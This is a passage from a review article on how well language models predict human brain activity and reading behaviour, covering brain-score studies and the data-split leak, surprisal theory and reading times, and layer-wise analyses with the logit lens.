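|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, read one sentence at a time (fMRI) | 10 | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Sentences, read one word at a time (electrodes on the cortex) | 5 | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Stories, heard (fMRI) | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

The ceilings are low enough that a model can reach them while leaving most of the measured signal unexplained. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10 percent of the variance in the recordings.

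Schrimpf and colleagues then asked which models scored well. They measured next-word prediction by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word of a text of N words. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Models that predicted words better also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on a collection of other language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, showed no such relation. They concluded that the language system is "optimized for predictive processing in the service of meaning extraction".

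Schrimpf and colleagues also tested the models with random weights. Untrained GPT2-XL still reached about 51 percent of the ceiling on average, and models that scored well untrained tended to score well after training (r = 0.74). They took this as a sign that the transformer architecture itself might have something in common with the brain.

### Activity before the word

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of prediction. If the brain predicts words, activity recorded before a word begins should contain information about it. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, report that Goldstein and colleagues found such information at above-chance levels, and that it remained after they removed simpler sources, such as how often one word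 follows another.

The timing makes this better evidence than a brain score, but it does not prove that the brain predicts the next word. Someone who has just heard "better late than" may still have "late" and "than" in mind. Those words nearly determine "never", so researchers could predict "never" from brain activity even if the brain had predicted nothing. Removing word pairs only partly solves this problem, because topic, grammar and longer phrases also make the next word easier to guess.

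Caucheteux and King's *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022) also found that models that predict words better predict brain activity better. But within a model, the middle layers matched the brain best, even though the last layers are best at predicting words.

### How shuffled splits leak information

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets from Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 study and found a flaw in that study's way of dividing them. The 2021 study used shuffled splits, which randomly assign individual sentences to the fitting set or the test set, so three sentences from a passage might be used for fitting and the fourth for testing. A contiguous split instead holds out whole passages for testing.

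Shuffling items before splitting them into training and test sets does little harm with pictures shown in random order, because a network's response to a picture doesn't indicate when the person saw it. It can do more harm with sentences from a passage. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so responses to sentences eight seconds apart are similar partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading. A language model also gives neighbouring sentences similar activations, because it processes each sentence in the context of the earlier ones. A regression can then predict the response to a held-out sentence by reproducing the responses to neighbouring sentences in the training set.

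To find out how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no information about words. It has one feature for each sentence in the experiment. Each sentence activates its own feature most strongly, and those of its neighbours in the same passage more weakly the further away they are. The second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have the values 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 on that passage's features, and 0 on all the others.

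If the other three sentences are in the fitting set, the regression uses the responses to them to set the weights on the passage's features, so its prediction for the second sentence will resemble the responses to the first and third. If the experimenter holds out the whole passage instead, those features are zero throughout the fitting set, so the regression cannot fit weights for them and can predict only the average response.

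With shuffled splits, this wordless model predicted the passage data better than GPT2-XL did. Feghhi and colleagues then measured how much of GPT2-XL's success it could account for:

Ω = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(wordless)) / R²(GPT2-XL)

R² is the share of variance explained in held-out data. Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 4 percent, the wordless model alone explains 5 percent, and the two together explain 5.6 percent. GPT2-XL then adds 0.6 points to the wordless model, which is 15 percent of the 4 points it explains alone. The wordless model accounts for the other 85 percent of those 4 points. In the two experiments that make up the passage data, the wordless model actually accounted for 82 and 63 percent of what GPT2-XL explained.

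Some of that variance may still come from language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic and are also presented close together in time. But a shuffled split cannot separate the effects of topic and timing, and a model with no information about the words should not be able to get the best score on a test of language processing.

The leak also changed which layers appeared to match the brain. GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted the passage data best with shuffled splits, but the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other). A researcher who used shuffled splits to choose which layer to link to the language network would probably have picked the wrong one.

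### Sentence length, position and word meaning

Using contiguous splits, Feghhi and colleagues next found that the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage were enough to explain an untrained network's brain score on the passage data.

A network with random weights can encode a sentence's length and position. The activation function in GPT2-XL's first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activations for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. GPT2-XL also adds a different vector to the input at each position in the text. Even when these vectors are random, sentences at similar positions have similar activations. Length and position accounted for 98 percent of the variance that the untrained network explained in one experiment and all of it in the other.

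For the trained network, they added features in order of complexity. Word meanings came from static embeddings, with nouns substituted for pronouns. Word senses distinguished, for example, a computer mouse from the animal. To represent sentence structure, they averaged a model's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that each set accounts for:

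| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Adding word meanings | 81% | 90% |
| Adding word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Adding sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of GPT2-XL's advantage over a sentence counter therefore came from representing the meanings of individual words, and context contributed a fairly small amount. The method somewhat favours this conclusion, because when simple and complex features explain the same variance, it credits that variance to the simple ones.

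Position may also be more than a nuisance variable. In the data from single sentences, a word's position accounted for 82 percent of what GPT2-XL explained. But activity at many of those electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence, and a feature that counts words will track that rise even if the rise reflects language processing. These data therefore cannot distinguish a model that represents the sentence's meaning from one that counts its words.

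### Repeating the comparison of models

Feghhi and colleagues' first paper focused on GPT2-XL, but the argument about prediction depended on differences between models. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 36 of the original models and several newer ones, using contiguous splits and ridge regression.

| Claim in 2021 | Result with contiguous splits |
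|---|---|
| Contextual models beat static word embeddings | Holds in all three datasets |
| Models that see only earlier words beat those that also see later ones | No consistent difference |
| A model that does well on one dataset does well on the others | Mostly disappears among contextual models |
| Better next-word prediction goes with higher brain scores | Disappears among contextual models |
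| The transformer architecture helps before any training | Position and word rate explain over 98% of untrained GPT2-XL's predictions |

The correlation with next-word prediction was still significant when the analysis included the two static embeddings, which predict both words and brain responses poorly. Without them, it was not significant in any dataset. With 34 models, a test would usually detect a true correlation of 0.44 but would miss one of 0.2 more often than not. A weak correlation could therefore still exist, but it would be poor evidence for a claim about the brain's objective.

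Part of the apparent advantage of models like GPT2-XL came from how researchers represent a sentence. They often use the activations at its last token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark), which is usually the full stop. With this method, models that see only earlier words significantly outperform models that see the whole sentence in 51 percent of comparisons on the passage data. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens instead, the figure fell below 10 percent.

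Position and word rate again performed well, about as well as the contextual models on the sentence data and better than them on the stories. Hadidi and colleagues note that noisy data and small samples may put large models at a disadvantage in such comparisons, because their regressions overfit more easily.

These results come from three small datasets. Hadidi and colleagues found that only one of 28 studies using other language recordings had shuffled its splits, and they describe the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, reviewing an earlier version in *Open reviews* (2025), accepted the correction but warned against generalizing it to the whole field. He pointed out that Caucheteux and King had used contiguous splits and found the correlation in much larger samples of 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG. He also questioned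 restricting the analysis to regions that respond strongly to all sentences, because an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences, and other regions may vary more.

The original group does not seem to have published a direct reply about the shuffled splits, although Idan Blank co-wrote both the 2021 study and the two critical papers. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge a different mistake on the page that hosts their code. They had given the models each sentence with all the earlier text on its topic, whereas participants read the passages in random order. They report that correcting this barely changes the scores.

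The closest thing to a reply is a change of method in *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), a study with Schrimpf as a senior author. It cites the first critique and holds out entire topics or stories, which halved the raw scores of trained models on the passage data. The study also required a measure to give lower scores when the model received random tokens instead of the real text. Regression passed this test, but CKA did not.

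The two groups still disagree about untrained models. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that untrained models score about half as high as trained ones even under the stricter test, and they attribute this to how the architecture combines words over time. Such an architecture will also tend to encode length and position, so their result needs the controls that Hadidi and colleagues applied.

### Useful features without a predictive brain

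Better data splits cannot show what a correlation between word prediction and brain scores would mean. Antonello and Huth found a correlation of 0.85 between next-word prediction and brain scores across 97 sets of features, taken from language models, translation systems and grammatical taggers. They used fMRI recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, and they avoided the leak between neighbouring scans by testing on separate stories.

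They then looked for other properties that correlated with brain scores as well as next-word prediction did. To test how generally useful each set of features was, they measured how well it could predict the other 96. This correlated with brain scores at 0.86. They also measured how well each set could predict the internal activations of a system that translates English into German, and this correlated with brain scores at 0.78. By the reasoning of 2021, one could conclude that the brain's language system is optimised for translating into German, which is implausible because none of the participants spoke German fluently.

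Antonello and Huth argue that predicting words is one good way to discover features of language. To guess the next word well, a model has to pick up parts of speech, topics and what pronouns refer to. A brain that needs the same features to understand speech will resemble the model, whatever the brain's objective is. In terms of the earlier Bayesian calculation, a high brain score is nearly as likely without a shared objective as with one.

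They also tested a consequence of the predictive theory within a single model. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the ability to predict the next word rises almost steadily, but the brain score peaked at the ninth layer and then fell sharply. To check whether the last layer matched any region that the ninth missed, they fitted regressions with each layer alone and with both together. The last layer explained no significant variance beyond the ninth anywhere in the cortex.

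This counts against the idea that some brain region holds a prediction in the same form as the model's last layer. It is weaker evidence about whether prediction is the brain's objective, because training to predict words also shaped the ninth layer. fMRI might also miss brief predictions about single words, because each scan covers several words. Antonello and Huth anticipate both points and reply that if the brain can have prediction as its objective without making any measurable predictions, defenders of that view should say what result would count against it. They leave open whether the brain makes predictions and claim only that encoding models have not shown that it does.

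Merlin and Toneva argued in 2024 that alignment between models and brains reflects more than next-word prediction and information about individual words. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) adds that researchers can train a model to predict brain activity poorly while staying good at language modelling, so a model's skill at predicting words does not determine how well it predicts brain activity.

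### Brain scores during training

Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself avoids some of the problems of comparing different models, because the architecture and the text stay the same. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this with eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens.

Brain scores peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of the way through training, and then levelled off or declined. This levelling off resembles the plateau in the brain scores of vision models. The correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction faded once the models became better than people at predicting words. Caucheteux and King had also seen brain scores and next-word prediction diverge during training.

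*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as subject-verb agreement, from functional competence, which is the use of language to reason and deal with the world. AlKhamissi and colleagues asked which of these developed along with the brain scores. Formal competence levelled off at roughly the same time as the brain scores, after about 4 billion tokens, while functional competence kept improving. This fits other evidence that the language network responds little to arithmetic and that people with damage confined to it can lose language and still reason.

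But many things improve early in training, so a shared timetable is only suggestive. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) used a more distinctive sign of language processing, the difference in how well models predict the left and right halves of the brain. Early language models predicted both halves about equally well, which was odd because language depends mainly on the left. Larger and better trained models predict the left half better. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier wanted to know what a model has to learn for this difference to appear.

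The researchers used fMRI recordings of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*, averaged across people, and ten stages in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. At each stage, they tested whether the model gave a higher probability to "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" than to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", along with thousands of similar pairs. They built similar pairs for sums and bracket sequences. The left-right difference appeared abruptly, over the same stretch of training as the ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It did not follow progress on sums, brackets, or tests of knowledge and reasoning. The pattern held in two Pythia models, and with French and Chinese listeners.

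The controls make a general effect of training a less likely explanation, but the evidence still shows only that the changes coincide in time. The finding is also in some tension with the 2021 result, in which scores on tasks that included grammaticality judgements did not predict brain scores. That study compared fully trained models, and most of them may already have been good enough at grammar that the differences between them didn't matter.

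The evidence on model size is less settled. Several studies have found that larger models predict the brain better, but larger models also have wider layers, which give a regression more features to combine. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 128 units from each model that responded more to sentences than to control strings. When they used only these units, a model's size no longer reliably predicted how well it matched the brain. But 128 units may be too few to show any advantage larger models have.

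### Concepts in words and pictures

If language models match the brain because they have learned generally useful features, the match should extend beyond the language network. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, tested this with fMRI recordings from 17 people who thought about 180 concepts, such as "bird" or "seafood". Each concept appeared in sentences, in clouds of related words and next to pictures. For every voxel, they calculated

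C = [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, clouds) + r(clouds, pictures)] / 3

where each r is the correlation, across the 180 concepts, between the voxel's average responses in two formats. A voxel that responds strongly to "bird" and weakly to "art" in all three formats has a high C.

All 15 models tested, including some trained only on text, predicted activity better in regions with a higher C, even among regions that respond weakly to language. The pictures came with the concept's name, so some of the consistency may come from reading the same word each time, but this explanation is less convincing for regions that respond weakly to language. A model trained only to predict words thus appears to contain some of the same information about concepts as regions that are not specialised for language.

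### What survives of the 2021 claim

Evidence still supports the broadest claim, which is that contextual language models contain information that predicts the brain's response to new text, generally better than static word embeddings do. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) found that the correlations persist when the number of dimensions is reduced. It is less certain how much of the match reflects language in context, because simple controls explain much of it in Hadidi and colleagues' analysis and in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*.

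The way the data were split into training and test sets inflated the near-perfect brain scores of 2021, and simple features account for most of the score that remains, so these results don't show that the language network is almost explained. The link between word prediction and brain scores does appear in larger datasets, but it weakens in well-trained models and is no stronger than the link between brain scores and how generally useful a model's representations are.

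The brain's resemblance to GPT2-XL is therefore little reason to think that the brain evolved or learned to predict upcoming words, although it may well predict them. A direct test would train the same architecture on the same text with different objectives, which Schrimpf and colleagues considered too expensive on a large scale. The closest comparison is between models that predict the next word and models that fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. Once Hadidi and colleagues had corrected the splits and the treatment of sentences, neither kind had a consistent advantage.

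## Linking word probabilities to reading times

Surprisal theory links language models to people through a single number per word, the word's probability given the words before it, whereas encoding models for language combine hundreds or thousands of activations to predict a brain response. The theory is one of the most explicit linking hypotheses about behaviour because it holds that less predictable words take longer to read and specifies how much longer.

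### From probability to milliseconds

The surprisal of a word w is

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the words before it)

and its unit is the bit. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. According to the theory, each bit adds the same amount of reading time. If we assume a cost of 4 milliseconds per bit, the second word should take 5 × 4 = 20 milliseconds longer than the first, provided that the two words are alike in other respects.

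The idea comes from *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001). Hale used a grammar with a probability attached to each rule, and a parser that kept track of every analysis compatible with the words so far. One test sentence was "the horse raced past the barn fell". This is a garden-path sentence, one whose opening leads people to the wrong analysis. They take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell", although the sentence is grammatical and describes a horse that somebody raced past a barn. In Hale's small grammar, every word before "fell" has a surprisal of 1 bit or less, while "fell" has 5.9 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 60. Another test sentence was "the banker told about the buy-back resigned". Adding "who was" after "banker" rules out the misleading analysis early and lowers the surprisal of "resigned" from 6.7 bits to 5.9.

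Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, gave a reason why difficulty should depend on the logarithm of probability. Levy treats understanding a sentence as spreading probability over its possible structures, and the difficulty of a word as the amount by which that distribution has to change. The measure of change is relative entropy,

D(new‖old) = Σ new(T) × log₂[new(T) / old(T)]

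where the sum runs over the structures T that are still possible. Suppose there are three structures with probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, and the next word rules out the first. The other two rise to 3/4 and 1/4. Both have doubled, so the change is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 1 bit. The word itself had a probability of 1/2, so its surprisal is also 1 bit. The two quantities always agree, because a new word multiplies the probability of every surviving structure by the same factor, 1/P(w).

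It follows that the reader's grammar and mental representations affect reading time only through the word probabilities they produce, which is why Levy calls surprisal a "causal bottleneck". If two theories of grammar assign identical probabilities to the same words, they make identical predictions about difficulty, however much their internal structures differ. This lets researchers use a language model without claiming that its layers resemble anything in the mind. The claim that only the probabilities matter has become the most disputed part of the theory.

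### How researchers test the link

The two most common measures of reading time are self-paced reading, in which people press a button to reveal each word, and gaze duration, the time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it. Long words and rare words take longer to read and also tend to be less predictable, so a correlation between surprisal and reading time could simply reflect length and frequency. Researchers therefore fit two regressions. The first predicts reading time from the length and frequency of the word and its neighbours, and the second adds the word's surprisal. The regressions include the neighbours because a difficult word tends to slow down reading of the words after it, an effect called spillover. The score is the gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal, which measures how much more probable the observed reading times become.

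Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, ran this comparison with ten language models on eight collections of English reading data. Surprisal improved predictions of held-out reading times in 79 of the 80 combinations, by an average of 0.0059 natural-log units per word. The gain is tiny for any single word, but over a thousand words it makes the observed reading times about 380 times as likely.

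### The shape of the relation

A gain of this kind shows that surprisal helps predict reading times, but not that each bit adds the same amount of time. One rival view is that readers prepare for likely words in advance and save time in proportion to a word's probability. If so, a drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 should slow reading 32 times as much as a drop from 1/64 to 1/128. Under surprisal theory, both drops add one bit of surprisal, and so 4 milliseconds in our example. A third possibility is that very surprising words are disproportionately hard, so each additional bit adds more time than the last.

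Studies have supported linear, sublinear and superlinear relations between surprisal and reading time. In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) found a linear relation, in which each extra bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) used carefully constructed sentences and estimated probabilities by asking people to guess the next word. They reported that reading time falls linearly with probability itself, which makes its relation to surprisal sublinear, levelling off at high surprisal. Hoover and colleagues (2023) reported a superlinear relation, in which each extra bit adds more time than the last.

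Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, compared possible relationships between predictability and reading time on six datasets with more than 2.2 million reading times. They fitted neural-network regressions that could learn any shape, and others that made reading time vary linearly with either probability or surprisal raised to the power 1/2, 3/4, 1, 4/3 or 2. On held-out data, probability did worst. Surprisal to the power 1, where each extra bit adds the same amount of reading time, did best among the fixed shapes, and the unconstrained regressions did not significantly improve on it.

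The sublinear result now looks doubtful. Guessing experiments measure low probabilities poorly, since a word that none of a hundred people guess might have a probability of 1/200 or 1/20,000. The theories differ most over such words. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's data with probabilities from GPT-2, the data were better fitted by a model in which each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time. Buggy and colleagues (2026) then used the same sentences in an eye-tracking experiment and also found a logarithmic relation between probability and reading time, reported in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*.

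The superlinear result has a different weakness. Hoover and colleagues used only the self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories corpus, the one dataset in which Shain and colleagues also found a superlinear advantage. In May 2025, the corpus's maintainers announced that these times were misaligned by one word in the original release.

The exact shape of the relationship between surprisal and reading time is still uncertain. Shain and colleagues found that raising surprisal to a power somewhat above or below 1 often fitted nearly as well as leaving it unchanged. The best shape also depended on the language model. With probabilities from GPT-3, squared surprisal fitted better than plain surprisal. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen some of the test passages in training, which would make the most surprising words in those passages look too predictable. An approximately constant increase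 in reading time per bit of surprisal is therefore a good summary of the data when the probabilities come from GPT-2.

### Words, tokens and characters

Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, argue that the choice of unit matters as much as the shape of the relation between word probability and reading time. Language models assign probabilities to tokens, which often do not match words. For example, GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", linguists usually split it into "do" and "n't", and a researcher who divides text at the spaces treats it as one word.

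The usual remedy is to add up the surprisals of a word's tokens. If a word has two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8, the sum is 2 + 3 = 5 bits. But this sum omits the probability that the word ends there. After "cat", for example, the text might continue as "category". If the model gives a probability of 1/2 that the word ends after "cat", the word's surprisal is one bit higher than the sum. Kiegeland and colleagues avoid the problem by converting the model into one that assigns probabilities directly to whatever units the researcher chooses.

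They tested several units of text with GPT-2 and the eye movements of 46 people reading 12 short texts. Surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration and total reading time for tokens and words, but not for characters, which people rarely look at individually. For the first fixation on a word, the result depended on whether each space was counted as part of the word before it or the word after it. The gains for different units are not directly comparable, because changing the unit also changes the number of observations and the control variables. The experiment therefore supports the argument that researchers should choose the unit deliberately, but it does not show which one predicts reading times best.

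### Why larger models fit worse

Among the small language models of the 2010s, those that predicted text better usually gave surprisals that fit reading times better. The pattern then reversed. Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that the surprisals of larger models fit reading times worse, and Riccio and Maturo found the same trend in 18 of 24 comparisons within model families. Shain and colleagues found that surprisals from the smallest version of GPT-2 fit reading times significantly better than those from GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

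The leading explanation is that large models are trained on far more text than any person reads, so they can predict rare words, such as names and technical terms, that surprise most readers. Suppose a word has a probability of 1/64 for a typical reader and 1/4 for a large model. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the reader's surprisal implies 24 milliseconds of extra reading time, but the model's implies only 8. Memory may also contribute, because a model can use the exact wording of a passage hundreds of words back, which people mostly forget. Oh and Linzen argued in 2026 that limiting models' memory is critical for improving the fit to reading times.

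Neither explanation counts against surprisal theory itself, which concerns the reader's own probabilities. A language model's probabilities only approximate the reader's, and beyond some point the approximation gets worse as the model gets better at predicting text. But if researchers can attribute every poor fit to the model rather than the theory, they need some way to judge how well a model approximates the reader other than its fit to reading times.

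### Reading predictions from the middle of a model

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, propose another way to resolve the anomaly. They point out that earlier studies took probabilities only from a model's last layer. A technique called the logit lens passes the activations of an earlier layer to the model's output stage, skipping the layers in between. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a linear map trained to make each layer's prediction resemble the final one. Neither technique uses human data.

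They applied both to 15 sets of human data, using models with up to 66 billion parameters. Besides reading times, the data included the Maze task, in which people build a sentence by choosing the better of two next words, and the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The table gives some of the gains in log-likelihood with the logit lens, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

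| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration (Dundee corpus) | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Self-paced reading (Natural Stories) | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Maze (Natural Stories) | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| N400 (sentences from a 2007 study) | 0.9 | 9.9 | 27.7 |

Fast measures generally matched shallow layers, and slower ones matched deep layers. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models did at least as well as smaller ones on most datasets. One exception was the Maze data from Natural Stories, where larger models still did worse.

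One proposal is that early layers resemble readers with limited memory. Early layers' predictions were close to those of a simple model that uses only the preceding word, and late layers' predictions were close to those of the largest model. Switching from the last layer to the best one improved the fit to reading times most for long and rare words, which would be expected if the last layer predicts those words better than readers do. The Maze task is also thought to require more use of context than ordinary reading, which would explain why its results match late layers.

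### Whether choosing a layer explains anything

Choosing the best layer for each measure adds a free parameter to the linking hypothesis. Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the layer and measured the fit on the same data. Their models had between 6 and 64 layers, so the largest had more chances of a high score by luck. Luck probably does not explain the whole result, because in several reading datasets where larger models had done worst, most of a large model's internal layers, often around 80 percent, scored higher than the best last layer in the same family.

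In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) ran a fairer test with people reading English as a second language. They chose the layer on 11 texts and tested it on a twelfth. The chosen layer still generally beat the last layer, but only slightly.

They also found that the best depth depends on the reader. In 10 of 12 models, surprisal's power to predict gaze duration lay in deeper layers for readers with small vocabularies than for those with large ones. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that weaker readers rely more on context to recognise words. This is plausible, but a shift towards shallower layers would also have been easy to explain, for instance by saying that weaker readers can keep less context in mind.

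The claim that fast measures match shallow layers is more informative, because it rules out certain results, some of which have occurred. In one set of sentences, gaze duration matched late layers best. Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm the order when they explored further measures, including second-pass reading times and a later brain response called the P600. In tests on 13 languages, the best layer was seldom the last but tended to be closer to it than in English. So the order holds roughly for four well-established measures in English. Choosing a layer would come closer to explaining reading if researchers could predict the layer for a new measure before seeing the data. So far they can only guess whether it will be early or late.

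Riccio and Maturo avoid choosing a layer for each measure. They ask instead at what depth a model settles on its prediction of each word. Let s₀, s₁, …, s_L be the word's surprisal before the first layer and after each of the L layers. The resolution depth is the average position of the changes, weighted by their size:

D = Σ vᵢ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, with vᵢ = (i − ½)/L

Suppose a four-layer model gives surprisals of 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3 bits for one word and 11, 11, 11, 9 and 3 bits for another. Both end at 3 bits, so surprisal theory predicts equal reading times, but their resolution depths are 0.19 and 0.81.

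Words that resolved late took longer to read, and so did the words after them, even when the regression already included final surprisal and the best single layer. The gain was very small, about 2 percent of the gain from surprisal, and it varied so much between corpora that the average, with each corpus treated as one sample, was not significantly above zero. This is partly because adding any two useless variables to a regression slightly worsens its predictions on new data. Resolution depth did better in seven of the eight corpora than a control that had the same disadvantage, in which Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers. Untrained networks showed no gain.

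If the effect is real, people, like the model, may need more time for some predictions than for others that end at the same probability, which would contradict Levy's causal bottleneck. Riccio and Maturo also give an explanation that is consistent with the bottleneck. The reader's probability may lie between the predictions of different layers, in which case resolution depth would improve the estimate of surprisal without measuring extra work. Reading times alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, so Riccio and Maturo propose experiments that vary how much computation a prediction needs while holding its probability fixed.

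### Sentences with misleading structures

Hale first supported surprisal theory with garden-path sentences, which are now the clearest evidence that the theory is incomplete. Researchers can use ordinary words to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then use that figure to predict how much a misleading structure should slow readers down. Suppose "fell" has 6 more bits of surprisal after "the horse raced past the barn" than after an unambiguous version of the sentence. At 4 milliseconds per bit, readers should slow down by 24 milliseconds. If they slow down by 100 milliseconds, surprisal does not explain the other 76.

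Readers slow down at strong garden paths by much more than language models predict. Huang, Linzen and colleagues tested this on a large scale in 2024 and found "no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty". This is consistent with the earlier successes on natural text, where strong garden paths are rare and have little influence on the overall fit.

A defender of the theory could reply that language models give the disambiguating word too high a probability, as they may do with rare words, but would need independent evidence of what readers expected. The alternative is to accept that revising a wrong analysis adds difficulty beyond the effect of surprisal. Shain and colleagues take roughly this view. They list garden paths among the influences that surprisal may not capture, and claim only that surprisal is an important cause of difficulty.

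According to Riccio and Maturo, Kuribayashi and others found in a 2026 follow-up that the change in a model's prediction between its first and last layers improves the fit to reading times for garden-path sentences. In the difficult parts of these sentences, deeper layers predicted reading times best, whereas shallow layers had done so in ordinary text. The best layer therefore depends on the sentence as well as the measure, which makes it harder to treat any one layer as the counterpart of early reading.

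### Whether surprisal is a theory

Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Surprisal is Not a Theory* that the now common practice of taking surprisals from dozens of language models and keeping whichever fits best tells us little about reading. Each model computes its probabilities differently and so amounts to a different linking hypothesis. Hale's surprisals, by contrast, came from a grammar, so testing them also tested a claim about what readers know.

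To show how different the computations are, they compared three models of similar size: GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The final probabilities that GPT-2 and Pythia gave to people's sentence completions correlated at 0.92, but the logit lens showed that the two models reached them differently. The probability of people's words rose gradually across Pythia's layers, but changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Pythia's top guesses in its early layers were mostly fragments of computer code and punctuation, whereas most of GPT-2's were ordinary words from the start.

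The reply comes from Levy's derivation. Futrell, Gibson and Levy argued in 2020 that surprisal theory can be neutral about representations because "the latent representation literally does not enter into the equation". In Marr's terms, the theory describes the problem a reader solves, and many algorithms can solve it. On this view, the experiments are irrelevant to the theory. GPT-2 and Pythia compute their probabilities differently, but the theory uses only the final probabilities, which largely agree.

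This reply works for the final probabilities, but it does not justify choosing a model by its fit to reading times. Two models' probabilities differ because the models themselves differ, for example in their memory, training text or tokens. A researcher who prefers the better-fitting model has taken a position on what readers are like, usually without saying which of these differences matters. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues reasonably ask researchers to state in advance which features of a model they consider plausible.

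The reply also doesn't support the findings about layers. An intermediate prediction depends on how a particular model computes, which the neutral version of the theory leaves out. For example, Riccio and Maturo traced much of the effect they measured with the logit lens to the first step of GPT-2 and OPT. These models use the same table of numbers to encode input words and to produce predictions, a design choice with no obvious counterpart in a reader. Linking gaze duration to an early layer is therefore a claim about internal processing, and it requires evidence that readers go through similar stages.

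Buxó-Lugo and colleagues see the misalignment in Natural Stories as a further warning. For years, researchers reported that surprisal predicted the effort of reading each word in that corpus, when the reading times actually belonged to a neighbouring word. Spillover may explain part of this success, since difficulty carries over from one word to the next and the regressions usually include the surprisals of neighbouring words. If so, a good fit in such a regression is weak evidence about when the effort occurs, and attempts to match early and late layers to early and late stages of reading depend on that timing.

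## Linking model outputs to human judgements and choices

Surprisal is a natural measure to link to reading times because readers plausibly have expectations about the next word. When people solve puzzles, judge similarity or choose between options, it is less obvious which model output should correspond to their behaviour. Shah and colleagues divide the work of linking a model to such behaviour into four stages: adapting the human task so that a model can attempt it, stating which model output corresponds to which human measure, measuring the fit, and comparing several models or altered versions of one model. The first three stages can show that a model fits under a particular link, but the fourth is needed to find out which features of the model produce the fit.

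### One puzzle, three readouts

Webb and colleagues based their digit puzzles on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people pick the shape that completes a patterned grid. They replaced each shape with digits for attributes such as its type, size and colour. A very simple version might have the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 ?. Webb and colleagues reported that language models did about as well as people. But the adaptation may have made the task easier, because the digits list the attributes that matter, which people otherwise have to work out from the picture.

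One possible link uses distances between the model's internal representations. If the activations change in the same direction from the first row to the second as from the second to the third, the model may have encoded the rule. Researchers have used the same kind of link for numbers. People take longer to pick the larger of 8 and 9 than the larger of 2 and 9, and in some models the representations of 8 and 9 are closer together than those of 2 and 9.

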